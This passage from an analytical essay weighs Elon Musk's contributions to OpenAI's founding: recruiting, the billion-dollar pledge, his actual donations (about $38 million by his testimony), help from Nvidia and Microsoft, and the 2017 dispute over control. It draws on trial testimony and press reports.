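The founding probably depended less on Sutskever. Brockman had been sending out contracts since November, and the other recruits and the announcement were more or less ready by the time Sutskever agreed to join on 11 December, little more than an hour before the announcement was due. OpenAI could perhaps have opened that week without him, but it would have been a much weaker laboratory, and some of the other recruits might then have considered offers from DeepMind.

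Musk's influence on Sutskever's decision is harder to judge. Sutskever admired Musk and expected him to provide the money, and with $6 million a year on offer at Google, he had good reason to ask who was backing OpenAI. He would quite likely have refused the same offer from Altman and Brockman alone. If so, Musk was necessary to the hire, though Brockman, who dealt with Sutskever's doubts and got his final answer, may have been just as necessary.

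The division of labour is easier to see with the next recruits. Brockman did the recruiting, and Musk, as an ambitious backer, removed the limits on what he could offer. In February 2016 Brockman was choosing the candidates and arranging the interviews, and he asked Musk and Altman how much he could pay. Musk told him to go higher. "Whatever it takes to bring on ace talent is fine by me," he wrote, adding that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

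### Karpathy's move to Tesla

In June 2017, while Musk was still on OpenAI's board, he hired Karpathy away from it. Brockman testified that Musk had asked for help at Tesla, and that Brockman, Karpathy and two others from OpenAI worked on self-driving there over several months. "It was pretty clear this was not something we could say no to," he said. Afterwards Musk told Brockman that he had "an apology and a confession": he had offered Karpathy the job of running Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and Karpathy had accepted.

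OpenAI's lawyers showed the jury an email in which Musk announced Karpathy's hiring. He called Karpathy arguably the number two in the world in computer vision, after Sutskever, and wrote that the OpenAI people "are gonna want to kill me but it had to be done". According to Lopatto and Robertson (2026), William Savitt asked whether a director should have encouraged Karpathy to stay, and Musk answered that people have a right to work where they like. Musk later testified that he had not asked Karpathy to leave and had hired him only after Karpathy said he was going.

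The email does not rule that out, but "it had to be done" is an odd way to describe hiring someone who had already decided to quit. The blogger ppb1701 writes in *Disappearing Emails* that Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who has four children with Musk, conceded in court that Musk had approached Karpathy first. That would directly contradict sworn testimony, and a personal blog is weak evidence for it. Musk had also told staff at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he had "no problem" with them pitching jobs to people at OpenAI.

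## How much Musk promised and paid, and what happened when he stopped

When Musk told Brockman in February 2016 to pay whatever it took for good researchers, he had already promised to provide whatever money OpenAI's other donors did not. He kept only a small part of that promise, but it helped the laboratory a good deal in its first weeks, before anyone had to pay much.

### The billion-dollar pledge

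Altman asked Musk for money in October 2015. According to The Verge's summary of the email, he suggested that Musk commit $100 million at first and give another $30 million over five years. But in November, $100 million was the target for the whole laboratory, so The Verge may have mistaken the total for Musk's share. Altman also hoped to have Bill Gates "locked down next week", but did not expect Mark Zuckerberg to give, because Facebook had its own AI laboratory. Gates was not among the nine donors in the December announcement, so other very rich backers were evidently not easy to find.

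On 22 November, after reading Brockman's draft of the announcement, Musk replied that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and wrote, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." The full text is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. When OpenAI quoted the email in March 2024, it cut the words "This is real", which show that Musk was offering a guarantee as well as suggesting a number for the press.

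According to the announcement, the $1 billion was the combined commitment of all nine donors, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Some later accounts attribute the whole commitment to Musk. For example, Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) says the nonprofit announced that Musk would eventually give as much as $1 billion. Musk had pledged no particular sum in public, but he had privately guaranteed the total. On the witness stand he conceded, "I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars, yes," according to The Verge's *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026).

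A pledge like this is useful even if nobody pays it for years, because it reassures recruits that the laboratory will last. It also let Altman and Brockman make offers before they had all the money. When they raised the founding team's salaries, they told the team that they were "financially committed to them", which was easier to believe with Musk's backing.

The laboratory needed much less. Paying ten people the founding team's salary of $275,000 would have cost $2.75 million a year. In July 2017, when OpenAI had 55 staff, Sutskever wanted to expand its computing cluster from 600 specialised chips to 5,000. He estimated that this would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. OpenAI could operate on tens of millions of dollars at first, so the billion mattered mainly for its effect on people's beliefs.

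### What Musk gave

Musk has lowered his own figure for his donations since his tweet of March 2023. A week after that tweet, he still wrote that he had "donated the first $100 million to OpenAI when it was a non-profit", as The Tribune's *Musk never donated $100 mn to ChatGPT developer OpenAI* reports. In May, he told Faber he had given half that amount.

The day after that interview, the technology site TechCrunch published a study of documents filed with the American tax authority and a state regulator. Its reporter, Mark Harris, could trace only about $15 million definitively to Musk. He also calculated that Musk could have given at most about $57 million. According to CCStartup, the filings showed that the nonprofit had received no more than $133.2 million through 2021, and other donors had given the rest of that. CCStartup's article suggests that Musk lowered his estimate because of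 the study. The interview came before the study was published, but Musk may have known about it because TechCrunch had apparently approached his lawyer.

The lawsuits produced firmer numbers. In his first *Complaint* (2024), Musk claimed to have given more than $44 million between 2016 and September 2020. Within days, OpenAI published a consistent figure of less than $45 million. At the trial, Musk said, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million."

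| Date | Amount | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | About $100 million | Musk's tweets, quoted in The Tribune | No breakdown |
| May 2023 | About $50 million | Musk on CNBC | An estimate; he said he was unsure of the exact number |
| May 2023 | About $15 million traceable, $57 million at most | TechCrunch's study, reported by The Tribune and CCStartup | Tax and regulatory filings through 2021 |
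| February 2024 | More than $44 million | Musk's *Complaint* | Contributions from 2016 to September 2020 |
| March 2024 | Less than $45 million | OpenAI | All the nonprofit had raised from him, against more than $90 million from others |
| April 2026 | $38 million | Musk's testimony, reported by Bloomberg | Quarterly payments, office rent and four cars |

Judge Gonzalez Rogers broke down the last figure in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Musk gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. *Looking Past Valuation Headlines*, by the legal-analytics company Darrow, counts five of the quarterly payments and adds four Teslas for key employees. The five payments and the rent, which was about a third of what Musk gave, come to $37.7 million, and the rest of the total is roughly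 the price of the cars.

Most of the gap between $44 million and $38 million seems to come from 2017. According to the complaint, Musk contributed nearly $20 million that year. But he made his last quarterly payment in May, and two of those payments plus a year's rent come to only about $13 million. The $38 million total is the better one to use, since Musk gave it under oath and the judge treated it as undisputed.

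TechCrunch found so little because Musk gave through intermediaries. While OpenAI was waiting for its tax exemption, it told him to donate through YC.org, a charity connected to Altman's firm. In 2016, the Musk Foundation gave $10 million to a charity connected to Altman, presumably YC.org. Later Musk used donor-advised funds run by Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gives money to a sponsoring charity, which legally owns it, and then recommends where it should go. The records can therefore show the sponsor's name instead of the donor's.

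In an October 2025 motion, OpenAI (2025) argued that because of this arrangement Musk could not sue over the donations, since he "did not make those donations". The judge denied the motion and noted that nobody had identified a case in which an intermediary failed to pass the money on. Whatever the legal merits, Musk deserves credit for the money he supplied and directed to OpenAI.

None of this rescues the $100 million as a sum of cash, since it is well above TechCrunch's maximum.

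### His share of the total

On OpenAI's figures, Musk supplied at most a third of what the nonprofit raised ($45 million of $135 million). With the $38 million from his testimony and TechCrunch's total of $133.2 million, his share is about 29%. *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reports Brockman's testimony that the nonprofit had received less than $150 million from donors, which would make Musk's $38 million at least a quarter of the total. These totals are much closer to the $100 million that Altman and Brockman had planned to raise than to Musk's $1 billion. Musk's figure was a poor forecast, but it was probably the better one to announce because the announcement was meant to attract staff.

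Musk's share was much larger at the beginning. In November 2017, he complained that he was supplying 70% of the cash. If he had given $25 million by then, everyone else had given about $11 million. According to Darrow, he estimated in the lawsuit that he had provided roughly 60% of the early funding. His share then fell quickly, because other people began giving more while he paid only rent. OpenAI raised just under $50 million in 2018, of which Musk gave about $3.5 million, according to his legal complaint.

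The early share is the relevant one for a claim about why OpenAI exists. It makes Musk by far the largest early donor, but it doesn't support his testimony that he provided "all of the initial funding". Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman testified to giving $3.75 million when the nonprofit started. That would have paid ten founding salaries for more than a year. Altman said he later gave employees equity he held in other companies, worth several times as much.

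Musk also contradicted the claim long before the dispute. In an email in April 2016, four months after the launch, he described OpenAI as a nonprofit "funded by me and a few others". In his 2024 complaint, he claimed only to have given more than any other donor in 2016 and in 2017. If he made five quarterly payments and the last was in May 2017, the first was in about May 2016, so someone else may have paid the first few months' salaries.

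Musk's damages expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, put Musk's share higher. He credited Musk with 50% to 75% of the nonprofit's part of the current value of OpenAI's for-profit company, so Musk could claim up to $109.43 billion from OpenAI, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk opposes OpenAI’s attempt to exclude Musk’s damages expert Dr. Wazzan* (2026). A similar calculation for Microsoft brought the possible total to about $134 billion.

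Unlike a count of donations, these percentages include Musk's contacts, business advice and credibility. OpenAI objected that Wazzan had never quantified those contributions or assessed anybody else's. Briefly's *Elon Musk accused of making up math to squeeze $134B from OpenAI* quotes him as testifying, "I don't need to know all the other people." It is hard to see how anyone could estimate one founder's share of a company's value without looking at the rest. Even Wazzan's highest estimate leaves a quarter to other people, so Musk's own expert did not treat him as the sole originator. The jury never had to choose a percentage.

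### Computers and reputation

Some of Musk's help did not appear in the financial accounts. In April 2016 he asked Jensen Huang of Nvidia whether OpenAI could buy an early unit of the company's new supercomputer, using the phrase "me and a few others" in his request. Huang promised OpenAI one of the first units. OpenAI received the machine, a DGX-1, as a gift later that year, and Musk was there when it arrived, according to his complaint. This supports his testimony that his connection with Huang was useful, but the machine came after the founding, so OpenAI cannot have needed it to open.

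His claim that only he could get Satya Nadella to pick up the phone is weaker. Nadella sent OpenAI's launch post to other Microsoft executives the day after it appeared, according to the judge's *Order*, so he was interested from the start. Musk also got Microsoft's proposed terms from Altman, in September 2016. Microsoft would provide $60 million of computing for $10 million and help promoting its products.

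Musk replied that the terms made him "nauseous", and he refused to have OpenAI "evangelize" for Microsoft. Altman had also disliked that clause and said Microsoft had already agreed to drop it. Four days later, Musk's chief of staff reported that Microsoft would go ahead with "no strings attached". Musk may have made the first call, and he did push for better terms, but Altman does most of the negotiating in these emails. At list prices, the $50 million discount was worth more than the total Musk gave OpenAI.

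Altman testified that Musk had "a lot of brand value" and called him a "critical contributor", though nobody can reliably put a dollar value on Musk's reputation. He also testified that when Musk left, people asked what it would mean for OpenAI's funding and whether Musk might take revenge. Altman had no reason to exaggerate Musk's importance in front of that jury, so his testimony is good evidence that other donors and staff had been relying on Musk's name.

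### The dispute over control and the end of his payments

In 2017 the founders realised they would need far more money than donations could bring in, and all four leaders discussed adding a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be its majority owner and chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly. One proposed division gave him 51.2% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever about 11% each. On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever warned him that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had had enough and would "no longer fund OpenAI" until they committed to the nonprofit. He testified that the others had gone back on what they had agreed. Brockman's private notes partly support Musk's distrust. In November, after he and Altman had assured Musk they wanted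 to keep the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit".

Musk had already stopped his quarterly payments to OpenAI by the time he threatened to stop funding it. He made the last one in May 2017. In August Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, told him he had "held off" on the next $5 million and asked whether to keep doing so, and Musk said yes. These dates support OpenAI's statement that Musk withheld money during the negotiations. Musk says he did so because he was losing confidence in the others, which may also have been true by August.

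Musk continued to pay the rent. He testified that he gave more than $10 million after the others reassured him about the nonprofit, Lopatto and Robertson report. Nearly all of that must have been rent, which he put at $3 million a year. He made his last payment on 14 September 2020. Eight days later OpenAI announced that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to its language model GPT-3, and Musk gave this as his reason for stopping, according to Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*.

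Altman testified that losing $5 million a quarter left OpenAI in "a very tough position" with "an extremely short runway of cash", according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and one of the nine original donors, paid for salaries and operations until OpenAI could raise more. OpenAI tried to raise $100 million in 2018 and got about half. The main donors included Hoffman's foundation, Amazon's cloud business, the video-game executive Gabe Newell and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation.

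On 17 December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even if it grew fast. Nine days later Musk replied that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%", and that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI did need far more money, but Musk was wrong to think it couldn't get it. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, about 26 times what Musk had given in total.

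So OpenAI could survive without Musk's quarterly payments from mid-2017 on, but it's much less clear that it could have started without him. In November 2015 the founders could show donors only a plan, a draft announcement and some job offers. By August 2017 they could show dozens of staff and a program that had just beaten the best human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk had paid for most of that.

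A smaller laboratory could probably have opened without Musk's money. Altman could cover the first salaries himself, and he and Brockman already had their own plan for raising money. Musk's guarantee to cover any shortfall from a billion dollars would have been harder to replace. Few people could credibly make that promise, and none of the released emails shows anyone else offering to.
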